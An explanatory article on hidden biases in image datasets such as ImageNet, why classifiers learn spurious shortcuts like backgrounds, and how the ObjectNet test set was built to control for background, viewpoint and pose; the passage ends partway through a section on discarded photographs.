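# Hidden biases in image training data and why classifiers fail when the data changes

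## How a collection of photographs acquires a bias

An image classifier takes a picture and returns the name of something in it, such as "teapot" or "Tibetan terrier". Engineers train one by running a large set of labelled photographs through a neural network, comparing its output with the labels, and adjusting its internal numbers a little each time so that wrong answers become rarer. Because nobody specifies what a teapot looks like, the network can learn anything in the photographs that helps to predict the label, including accidents of how people took and gathered them. Researchers call such an accident a dataset bias, meaning a regularity that comes from the way people collected the images and does not hold in the world at large. A classifier that relies on one can do well for years on familiar photographs and then fail on new ones, as classifiers did on ObjectNet, a 2019 test set that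 showed household objects in unusual places and positions.

To test a classifier, developers hold back some of the labelled photographs, run the finished program on them and count the correct answers. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the program's first guess is the correct label, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its first five guesses. Top-5 accuracy is useful because a photograph with one official label often shows several things. A picture labelled "desk" may also contain a lamp and a keyboard. With 1,000 possible labels, random guessing gives a top-1 accuracy of 0.1% and a top-5 accuracy of 0.5%. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 and turned the field towards deep learning, reached a top-5 accuracy of about 85%.

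### How ImageNet was made

ImageNet is the collection behind most of the research on this subject. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, started with WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into sets that each stand for one concept. It has about 80,000 such sets for nouns, and the team aimed to find 500 to 1,000 clean photographs for each. They sent the synonyms to several image search engines, which would return a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query. To get more, they added broader words (for "whippet" also "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them over 10,000 candidates per concept on average, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

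Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, sorted the candidate pictures. Each worker saw the definition of a concept, a link to Wikipedia and a batch of candidates, and marked the pictures that contained the object. A picture was included only if a convincing majority voted for it. The number of votes required varied, because people agree faster on whether a picture shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat. An independent group checked 80 of the concepts and found 99.7% of the pictures correct.

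The full ImageNet grew to 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts, but "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always refers to accuracy on the smaller competition version that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. This version has 1,000 classes, none of which contains another, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers collected the validation and test photographs by the same method as the training photographs. This is fair for a competition, but it also means that a bias in the collection method appears in both the training and test images, so a classifier can rely on that bias without losing accuracy on the test.

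Deng's team wanted variety. They told workers to accept pictures of an object regardless of clutter or occlusion, and they tested the result by averaging all the pictures of a class into one and measuring the size of the compressed file. Varied pictures average out to a grey blur, which takes up little space, and ImageNet's averages took up less than those of Caltech-101, an older collection. But this test measures variety within a class, so it can miss a background that the whole class shares. Pictures of a thousand boats, each on a different stretch of water, would also average out to a blur, even though water would still predict the label "boat".

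### Where the biases get in

The first bias exists before researchers collect any images. Photo-sharing sites such as Flickr hold pictures that people wanted others to see, and in *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues argue that this leaves many backgrounds, rotations, lighting conditions and even kinds of object underrepresented. They give the example of chairs, which in ImageNet tend to stand upright in rooms where one expects them, photographed from a handful of directions. Hardly anyone posts a picture of a chair lying on its back in a bathroom. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) calls all of this capture bias, a term that also covers the choice of camera.

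Photographers also introduce bias by how they frame their subjects. *Corner Cases* (2025) notes that people tend to put whatever interests them in the middle of the frame, and *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) calls ImageNet extremely biased in the sizes and positions of its objects, citing the eyes of Tibetan terriers as an example. How much the centring matters is less clear. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) compared accuracy after zooming in on nine positions in each picture. At the worst off-centre position, accuracy was at most about 5 percentage points lower than at the centre on ImageNet, but about 23 points lower on ObjectNet. Object size probably explains part of the smaller drop on ImageNet. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the object fills 35.8% of the picture in the average ImageNet class, against 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an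 earlier benchmark, so an off-centre crop will often still include a good part of it.

Search engines also introduce bias. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, searched Google's images for "mug" and found that almost all the handles pointed right. A search engine ranks pictures by how well they match the query, and ImageNet's makers could take only the top results, which are likely to be typical pictures. They queried several engines in several languages, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

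*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) compares ImageNet with LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, and concludes that letting people select pictures by looking at them made ImageNet less diverse. Presumably, people checking for whippets accept a photo of one in profile on a lawn more readily than a blurred photo of one from behind. The paper recommends that future collectors choose candidate images by a short text description, so that a picture's appearance has less influence on the choice.

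Labels cause two further problems. First, one annotator may label as "grass" what another labels "lawn", so the same kind of picture can carry different labels in different collections. Second, a classifier learns a class by contrast with everything else in the collection. If few of the pictures without boats show rivers, lakes or sea, the classifier may learn to recognize boats by the water around them. Torralba and Efros call this weakness negative set bias.

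### Shift, spurious correlation and control

Write x for an image and y for its label. A dataset is then a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting that image together with that label. Distribution shift means that this distribution differs between the data used for training and the data on which the model is tested or put to work:

p_train(x, y) ≠ p_test(x, y)

The joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y), and this gives the standard kinds of shift.

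- Covariate shift: p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. A new camera makes every picture grainier, but the same picture still deserves the same label.
- Label shift: p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Mugs become nine times as common as hairbrushes, and each looks as it did before.
- A changed link between a feature and a label: for some feature b of the image, such as the room in the background, p(y|b) changes.

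Most of the failures in this subject occur because the link between a label and some other feature of the image changes. Suppose an invented collection has 500 photographs of mugs, 450 in kitchens and 50 in bathrooms, and 500 of hairbrushes, 450 in bathrooms and 50 in kitchens. Then p(mug | kitchen) = 450/500 = 0.9, and a classifier that ignores the object and uses only the room is right 90% of the time. It also scores 90% on held-out pictures from the same source. If the same objects are photographed in rooms chosen by coin toss, p(mug | kitchen) drops to 0.5 and the classifier's accuracy drops to 50%. If the original proportions are reversed, so that 90% of the mugs are in bathrooms and 90% of the hairbrushes are in kitchens, accuracy falls to 10%.

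A mug in a bathroom is still a mug, so p(y|x) for the whole image stays the same, and a statistician could also call this covariate shift. The classifier fails because it learned p(y|b) rather than p(y|x). p(y|x) would change only if the labelling changed, for instance if new annotators started to count lidded travel cups as mugs.

The link between kitchens and the label "mug" is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data, but being in a kitchen is not part of what makes an object a mug. The coin toss is a control, which means it assigns a property such as the background at random so that the property cannot predict the label. For a label y and a background b, this means p(y|b) = p(y). Laboratory scientists have long used controls, and Barbu and colleagues complain that builders of image datasets relied on size instead.

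Besides background, the properties that come up most often are geometric, and the word "rotation" causes a lot of confusion. A photograph might show a mug standing on a kitchen table with its handle to the right.

Viewpoint is the direction from which the camera sees the object and its surroundings. When the camera moves from beside a mug to directly above it, the mug looks like a ring with a stub on one side, against a background of tabletop. Object pose is how the object itself is turned in three dimensions. If someone lays the mug on its side while the camera stays beside it, the table looks the same but the mug shows its base or its opening. Image-plane rotation means turning the finished picture, as one turns a printed photograph, so the mug and table tilt together and no hidden side of the mug comes into view.

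Moving the camera and turning the object can show the same side of the object. A mug photographed from above and a mug tipped towards a level camera can look the same, so that the two pictures differ only in their surroundings. In ObjectNet, "rotation" means the object's pose.

### The dataset-identification test

If collection habits leave a trace, a classifier should be able to tell from a photograph alone which dataset it came from. Torralba and Efros tested this with a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 training images from each of 12 datasets, including ImageNet, and trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier of the time, to name the source. The best version was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for random guessing, and accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

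Much of that could reflect the datasets' different purposes, since some collected landscapes and others single objects. A second test therefore used only cars, cropped out of their surroundings, from five datasets. The classifier correctly identified the source of 61% of them, compared with 20% for guessing. Side views were especially common in Caltech-101, as were racing cars in ImageNet, and the cars in LabelMe often stood behind a small object.

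Over the next decade, datasets grew from thousands of images to billions, and their makers hoped that scale would remove such quirks. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three web-scale collections: YFCC (100 million Flickr pictures), CC (12 million captioned pictures from the internet) and DataComp (a billion captioned pictures from Common Crawl, an archive of the web). They trained a modern network on a million images from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the source correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When WIT (pictures from Wikipedia), LAION and ImageNet were added, accuracy across the six datasets was still 69.2%. A network with only 7,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the usual size, reached 72.4% on the original three.

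People are far worse than networks at telling which dataset an image came from. Twenty researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a check, Liu and He also split YFCC at random into three pretend datasets. A network could memorise the training images if there were few enough of them, but on new images it did no better than chance. The networks' success on the real datasets therefore comes from differences between those datasets.

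Identifying those differences is harder. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed one kind of information at a time from the same three collections and trained a new classifier on each altered version. Their baseline classifier, trained more briefly on the unaltered images, was 82.0% accurate.

| What remained of each image | Accuracy naming the dataset |
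|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| A reconstruction from a compressed code | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only (low frequencies) | 70.4% |
| A map of which object class is where | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption written by a language model | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
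| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| One average colour | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Almost every cue in an image helps identify which dataset it came from. A classifier can name the dataset nearly two times in three from a single sentence of text about the image, and even the average colour helps, because YFCC's pictures are darker. Zeng and colleagues trace much of this to how the images were collected. YFCC comes from Flickr, where people post outings, landscapes and gatherings. DataComp has many products and graphics on clean backgrounds, and the fewest kinds of object per picture. Its makers had kept images that resembled ImageNet's, so ImageNet's bias towards single objects may well have passed into a collection about 70 times its size.

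In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) think that most of the 84.7% accuracy has little to do with content. The three collections store pictures at different typical sizes, and resizing them to the standard input size leaves faint traces of the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou made 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. Three trained dataset classifiers each assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. Classifiers trained only on what resizing removes from an image scored 88% to 89%, higher than classifiers trained on the images themselves. When the researchers used features from a network called DINOv2 to group images by content, without dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time.

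The textures are good evidence that image size affects these classifiers. The other two results are weaker than they look. The fine detail that resizing removes includes the edges of objects, so those classifiers had content to work with too. Grouping without labels finds the largest differences among images, such as those between portraits and landscapes, and can miss a smaller but real difference between datasets. The captions also suggest a difference in content, since they can hardly carry traces of resizing. Saleknia and Sabokrou themselves find some remaining difference in subject matter, with people and indoor scenes in CC, commercial pictures in DataComp and outdoor views in YFCC. The collections probably do differ in content, but by less than the 84.7% figure suggests.

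The game of guessing which dataset a picture came from measures whether the distribution of images, p(x), differs between two collections, but such a difference often doesn't harm a classifier. If every picture in one dataset is slightly darker than every picture in another, the two are trivial to tell apart, yet darkness doesn't help separate cats from dogs within either. The difference causes harm only if it correlates with the label. The game can also miss a harmful bias. If both collections draw on search engines that mostly return mugs with right-facing handles, the handles won't help anyone tell the collections apart, but a classifier trained on either may misclassify a mug whose handle faces left.

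Finding out about harm takes a different experiment, which is to train on one dataset and test on another. Torralba and Efros did this for cars with six datasets. They scored each classifier by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards ranking pictures with a car above pictures without one. The average was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they did not. The classifier trained on ImageNet fell from 57.4 to 34.4. The one trained on PASCAL VOC barely fell at all, from 35.2 to 32.6, although PASCAL's cars had a recognisable look of their own, with unusual viewpoints. (It had some help from two test sets that were easy for nearly everyone.)

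The modern collections have no common set of labels, so Liu and He could not repeat the car test. They trained networks without labels and compared how well each network met its training objective on each collection. The network trained on a given collection still did best on that collection. The network with the best average across all six was trained on an equal mixture of them, with no more images in total than any single collection had supplied.

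## Why training exploits accidental cues

Training rewards only a low average error on the training set. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) notes that nothing in training stops a model from using only cues that have no causal connection with the label. The classifiers in the car experiments could in principle have learned what a car looks like and ignored everything else in the pictures, but training did not require them to.

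### The cow and the camel

The standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a training set holds 10,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and that a network can extract two cues from each. The animal's shape gives the right label in 85% of the photographs, since some animals are far away or half hidden. The background, grass for cows and sand for camels, gives the right label in 95%. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the label, so that a cow with an unclear shape is no more likely than any other cow to stand on sand.

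| Shape cue | Background cue | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8,075 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,425 |
| Right | Wrong | 425 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 75 |

The cues conflict in 1,850 photographs, and the background indicates the correct class in 1,425 of them. A classifier that always follows the shape makes 1,500 mistakes, and one that always follows the background makes 500. No other way of combining the two cues makes fewer mistakes than that.

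Log-odds give the same result in a form that works for any number of independent cues. A cue that is right with probability p has log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)), which measures how much it counts as evidence:

shape: ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73

background: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

Because the two animals are equally common, the evidence for "cow" is found by adding these numbers for cues that point to a cow and subtracting them for cues that point to a camel. A cow-shaped animal on sand scores 1.73 − 2.94 = −1.21, which corresponds to a 77% probability that it is a camel. The best rule for this training set therefore classifies it as a camel, and follows the background whenever the two cues conflict.

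Training pushes a network towards this rule. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy loss, is −ln(p) for each picture, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The best classifier that uses only shape has an average loss of 0.42, the best that uses only the background has 0.20, and the best that uses both has 0.14. Since the learned rule always chooses the label that fits the background, its accuracy on new photographs equals the share in which the background matches the animal.

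| New photographs | Rule learned in training | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds as in training (95% match) | 95% | 85% |
| Random backgrounds (50% match) | 50% | 85% |
| Reversed backgrounds (5% match) | 5% | 85% |

The outcome depends on the mix of photographs. If the background had matched in only 80% of the training pictures, its log-odds would have been 1.39, less than the shape's 1.73, and the best rule would have followed the shape in every conflict. It would then have scored 85% whatever happened to the backgrounds. The switch comes at 85%, where the two cues are equally reliable. (Below 15% the background becomes the stronger cue again, with grass now pointing to camels.)

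A rule like the one learned from the 95% set is a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and fails once the correlation changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) did much to popularize the term, using it to connect many failures that researchers had studied under separate names.

A model that gives up a shortcut does worse on familiar data, by 10 percentage points in this example. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a general version of this for regression models with many input features. It measures reliance on the background by replacing the original object with an unrelated one, keeping the background, and checking how much the model's output still varies with the original image's correct label. There is a trade-off between this reliance and the loss on ordinary test data, so some reliance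 can improve the test result.

The order in which a network learns cues can make matters worse. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, by gradient descent, a series of small steps that each reduce the loss. Each picture pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. At the start this is 0.5 for every picture. Suppose 95% of the pictures show an animal against its usual background, and the network first learns to give 95% probability to the animal usually found against the background it sees. The average probability on the wrong answer falls to 0.095, so the push towards using the shape is less than a fifth of what it was. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured such fading in a classifier of toxic comments. The push from comments that fitted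 the spurious correlation soon almost vanished, while the push from the exceptions started high and decayed later.

### When the shape would be enough

In the example, the background supplies information that the shape lacks. In real photographs, however, people can often name the animal in nearly all images from the animal alone. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* why classifiers rely on backgrounds even when the animal alone is enough.

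Nagarajan and his co-authors studied deliberately easy tasks. The true cue completely determines the label, a straight boundary can separate the classes, and the background is a single number with two possible values that matches the label only some of the time. The simplest version has just four kinds of example: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand and camels on grass. A maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, ignores the background here, however strong the correlation. Something else must therefore explain the failures, and they found two causes, which they call skews.

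The geometric skew concerns the size of a linear classifier's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies each feature before adding up the results. The maximum-margin solution is the set of weights with the smallest overall size that still puts every training example on the correct side by a fixed margin. In the team's experiments on pictures of handwritten digits, this minimum size grew with the number of training examples, probably because larger sets contain more unusual cases. Separating all the cows from all the camels by shape therefore takes large weights. The weights can be smaller if the classifier uses the background for the many typical pictures and the shape only for the few exceptions, which small weights can separate.

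Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the pictures. If the background is coded as +1 or −1, its weight w in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When exceptions are few, r is small, and at r = 0.01 the background weight is at least 0.8. As the exceptions approach half of the data, r approaches 1 and the upper limit on the weight approaches zero. When the weight is near 1, reversing the background lowers an example's score by about 2, which is enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1.

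To test this, the team trained classifiers to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, adding a number to each input to stand in for the background. They varied how often this number matched the label in training from 50% to 100%, then completely reversed the relationship in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as the training correlation rose. The same reasoning led them to another failure, in a deep network that sorted cats from dogs. They tinted most of the training pictures blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal, and tested only on green pictures. Accuracy dropped by at least 20%, although tint and label were uncorrelated. They traced the drop to a correlation, invisible to the eye, between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels.

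Statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. In the four-example task, gradient descent would reach the harmless maximum-margin solution if it ran forever, but it picks up the background in its first steps. At that point all the pictures contribute equally to the gradient, so the background weight changes in proportion to the share of matching pictures minus the share of conflicting ones, which is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the cows and camels. Later steps reduce the background's relative influence, but slowly, because the gradient is by then tiny. Nagarajan's team proved that the background's influence relative to the shape's shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, multiplied by a factor that grows with the correlation. In their upper bound, this factor is ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the background cue. Halving 1/ln t requires squaring t, so a classifier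 that has trained for 1,000 steps would need a million to halve that term.

To separate the two skews in a real network, the team made two copies of every image, one with an added feature that matched the label and one with a feature that conflicted with it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry of the data, so any extra reliance on the added feature had to come from the statistical skew. When the added feature changed, networks trained on the unbalanced set lost more accuracy than networks trained on the balanced set, both for digits and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

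A classifier's reliance on a spurious cue can depend on the learning method as well as the data. Li and colleagues compared two methods on artificial data in which the true cue was enough to identify the class and the spurious cue was right 90% of the time. Logistic regression, which learns only to separate the classes, gave the spurious cue considerable weight until it had thousands of examples. Linear discriminant analysis, which models what each class looks like, gave it almost none after 16 examples. This advantage disappeared when the researchers made the true cue four times as noisy, so linear discriminant analysis isn't safer in general.

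### Simple cues and prominent cues

Two cues that predict the label equally well can differ in how easily a network learns them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures this by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible from one feature. If all the high values of a feature belong to one class and all the low values to the other, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature, it needs four.

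Researchers built artificial datasets that combined one simple feature with many banded ones, all of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they randomly shuffled the values of some features among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, but shuffling all the others had no effect, even when there were 249 of them.

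In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit on top and a small photograph below. A zero always appeared above a car, and a one always appeared above a truck. Four widely used networks classified these images perfectly but relied on the digit alone. The photographs were not too difficult to classify, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on cars and trucks without digits.

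Networks relied on a simple feature even when doing so lowered their accuracy on familiar data. When the data contained a simple feature that allowed at most 95% accuracy and banded features that allowed 100%, networks used the simple one and scored about 95%. The same networks reached 100% once the researchers removed the simple feature.

This result is stark, but it applies to photographs only if spurious features tend to be the simple ones, which Shah and colleagues openly present as a guess. Nobody has a way to measure the simplicity of "grass" or "the outline of a cow" by counting boundaries. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues explain that such demonstrations used partly artificial images because there was no general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias rigorously, though only for networks with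 a single hidden layer.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Availability is broader than simplicity, because a cue can also be more available if it is large or appears many times. They define bias as a model's reliance on the cue minus that of the statistically best classifier for the same data. By this measure, the best classifier in the cow example has no bias, even though it fails when backgrounds change.

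In the main experiments, each example had a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a less reliable feature made more available by magnifying its values. With enough magnification, networks relied mostly on the less reliable feature. When that feature was right 85% of the time and magnified 64 times, the bias grew as layers were added to the network. In an image version with a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 (a standard deep network of modest size) relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour was the better guide. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks use them so readily.

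A third experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. The bird matched its label in 99% of images throughout, and the researchers varied how often the background matched the bird. As the background matched more often, accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

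Hermann's team also analysed the bias mathematically in a very wide network with one hidden layer and the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. The network is biased towards the more available of two features if that feature also has the larger product when its magnification is multiplied by the distance of its class averages from the midpoint. If the features are equally predictive, the network is therefore always biased towards the more available one, and enough magnification can make up for lower predictivity. A linear network has no such bias. The proof relies on several approximations, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

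Linear networks showed no bias in the experiments by Hermann's team, which seems to contradict Nagarajan's results on linear classifiers. The difference probably comes from the set-ups. Hermann's team trained on 3,200 examples with 100 input values each and overlapping classes, so no linear model could fit every example. Nagarajan's geometric skew arises when a model has enough freedom to fit them all.

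Theorists have not yet agreed on a definition of a shortcut feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that a feature is a shortcut only relative to another feature the model could have used, so any definition must compare features. In a training set of coloured digits, for instance, either the colour or the digit can be enough to classify the images correctly. The paper measures a model's bias between two such features as half the difference between its scores on them.

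### Why a larger model may not help

Making a network bigger can increase its reliance on an easy accidental cue, even though a bigger network could learn the difficult cue too. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in two tests in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They divided the pictures into groups by label and spurious feature, such as water birds on land, and recorded worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. To help the small groups, they made every group count equally in the training loss.

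One test was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with very few blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 74.4% for the narrowest network and fell below 40% for networks wide enough to fit every training picture. On Waterbirds, the best small model reached 73.4% and the best large model 57.6%. Average accuracy improved with size in both tests, so anyone choosing by average accuracy alone would have picked the models that did worst on the rare groups.

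Their explanation is that a large enough model can fit every training picture, including the exceptions, by memorising details peculiar to each one. In the cow example, a model that follows the background has 500 exceptions to memorise, while a model that follows the shape has 1,500. Memorising more pictures takes larger weights, and training tends towards solutions with small weights, so the model tends to follow the background. Counting the rare groups more heavily doesn't help once the model fits every picture, because it no longer affects which solution training approaches. In simulations, the harm from using a larger model depended on how unequal the groups were in size. When the groups were equal, larger models did better even on the group they classified least accurately.

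The result applies mainly to training that gives rare groups extra weight. Without that weight, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size, so a larger model could do little further harm. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found no improvement on Waterbirds when they moved from a 50-layer to a 152-layer network. In all these tests, the training set stayed the same as the model grew, but in practice larger models are usually trained on more data.

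### Equal scores, different rules

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the positions changed. At least three rules would have worked in training: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The researchers intended the network to use shape, but nothing in the training data favoured that rule over the others.

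This differs from the cow example, where the training data favour relying on the background. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the cow type of failure structural and attribute the star type to underspecification. Underspecification means that a training procedure can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which model it returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that set the starting weights.

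As with the mugs and hairbrushes, testing on held-out pictures from the same source reveals neither kind of failure. If shape in the cow example were also right 95% of the time, a classifier that used only shape and one that used only background would both score 95% on held-out pictures. On random backgrounds, the shape classifier would still score 95%, but the background classifier would score 50%. In the original example, the held-out test is misleading because the background classifier scores 10 points higher than the shape classifier.

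D'Amour's team looked for underspecification by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies had almost identical top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the seed alone made a real difference to accuracy on those images.

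On average, two of the 50 copies gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 16% of ImageNet images (or 25% for the ImageNet classes that also occur in ObjectNet). Some disagreement is unavoidable when models are mostly wrong, because they can give different wrong answers. But their accuracies on ObjectNet varied by only 0.2 points around an average of 25.9%. This variation was larger than chance would produce, but far smaller than the drop in accuracy from ImageNet, which all 50 copies shared. Random differences in training therefore explain very little of that drop. Shared causes, such as biases in the photographs all 50 learned from, are a more plausible explanation.

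The same team trained ten classifiers of eye disease that differed only in the random seed used for their last training stage. Their results varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude from such differences that listing likely shortcuts in advance may miss the one a particular model uses. Suppressing one shortcut can also strengthen another, which complicates training methods meant to remove them.

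### When context is legitimate evidence

Cows stand on grass more often than camels do, so a classifier that ignored the background would lose useful information. People use context too, and Geirhos's team cites experiments in which they recognised objects faster in their expected surroundings. But according to the same literature, people's answers suffer much less than a network's when the context is missing.

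A good classifier would weigh shape against background separately for each picture, according to how reliable the shape is. If an animal is close and well lit, its shape may be 99.9% reliable, which gives log-odds of 6.9, and a background with log-odds of 2.94 can't overturn that. If the animal is a blur on the horizon and its shape is only 60% reliable, the log-odds are 0.4 and the background should decide. In the worked example, the shape was equally reliable in every picture, which is why the background won every conflict.

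Relying on context is an error when context predicts the label less reliably in use than it did in training. A classifier for one farm's cameras can safely use that farm's grass to recognise cows, but the same classifier will fail in a feedlot. It is also an error to give context more weight than its reliability in training justifies. Hermann's team measured this excess weight, which lowers accuracy even on images like those in the training set. Average accuracy can also be the wrong goal, because a car's vision system has to recognise a cow on a motorway, however rarely one appears there.

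Some cues predict the label well but are unusable because of what the classifier is for. D'Amour's team cites a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was excellent evidence, perhaps better than anything else in the picture, since the doctors may have known things the photograph didn't show. But the network was supposed to help make that judgement, before any ink was drawn.

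## How ObjectNet was built and what it found

Exposing a shortcut requires photographs in which the background, the viewpoint and the object's pose don't help predict the label, and people seldom post such photographs online. Recognition systems do much better on simulated scenes than on real ones, so Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph objects in their own homes instead of rendering the images with computer graphics. According to MIT CSAIL's announcement, *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world’s best vision models*, planning the project and designing an app took three years, and collecting the photographs took one more. ObjectNet, published in 2019, has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of household object, as many photographs as ImageNet's validation set.

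### From a name to a photograph

The team started from a list of 420 common household objects. They removed 55 that workers could not easily move (beds), could not safely handle (fire alarms), could not photograph without risking privacy (people) or did not agree on (armbands). They also removed 52 that were too rare, such as golf clubs, which left 313.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which had also supplied ImageNet's annotators, took the photographs. Each worker saw ten object names and picked one that was at hand, or asked for ten more. Workers needed a choice because few homes contain all 313 objects, but this made them likely to photograph the most common ones. To counter this, the team offered common objects less often and rare ones more often. The classes were fairly even in size, averaging about 160 photographs with a standard deviation of 44.

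Workers received object names of one to four words, without example pictures. A worker who has just seen a picture of a white mug will probably look for a white mug, so example pictures would have introduced a new bias into the dataset. The team made an exception for forks and spoons, supplying rough sketches because workers could not agree on which side of a fork was which.

The worker then moved to a phone, where the app chose a room, a camera angle and a pose at random. Randomizing each one counteracts a habit of ordinary photographers. *Growing ObjectNet* (Mayo, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gives everyday examples of these habits.

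| Property | Settings | Habit it counteracts |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Kitchen, living room, bedroom, bathroom | Plates appear in kitchens, seldom in messy bedrooms |
| Viewpoint | From above, at 45 degrees, from the side | Hardly anyone photographs a plate at eye level |
| Object pose ("rotation") | 50 orientations | Chairs rarely lie on their sides |

Pose was the hardest of these to explain to workers. The app displayed a box with faces named to suit the object, such as the front and top of a chair. The box started upright and facing the viewer, then turned into the required pose. A second animation showed where to hold the camera. Workers could not reliably remember the pose after the animation ended, so the app also drew the box in its final pose over the live camera image, and they lined up the object with it.

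Several details of the box came from trial and error. Using a cube for every object confused people, so each class got a box with roughly the proportions of its objects. Objects that look the same all the way round needed only one named axis, and spherical ones needed none. The app also showed a car turned in the required direction in about a third of the trials. The dataset contains no cars, so seeing one could not steer people towards a particular kind of chair or teapot.

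Four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 poses make 600 combinations, so a class with 160 photographs can cover little more than a quarter of them. A control doesn't require full coverage, as long as every class has the same chance of appearing in each setting.

Finally, the worker confirmed that the photograph showed the right kind of object and was not too blurry. The whole task took about a minute and a half, at an average wage of $10 an hour, so the photographs cost roughly $24,000 in wages. That was much less than the cost of four years of researchers' time.

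### Why half the photographs were thrown away

The team received 95,824 photos from 5,982 workers, checked every one by hand and kept 50,000. Some rejected photos had more than one fault, so the shares below add up to more than the 48% removed.

The largest group, 23%, were photographs of screens, taken by workers who did not own an object and photographed a picture of it instead. Barbu and colleagues removed these because models recognise them very easily. The removal seems justified because a picture from the web keeps its usual background and camera angle, whichever room the screen is in. Removing every image that models find easy, however, would bias a test against them.

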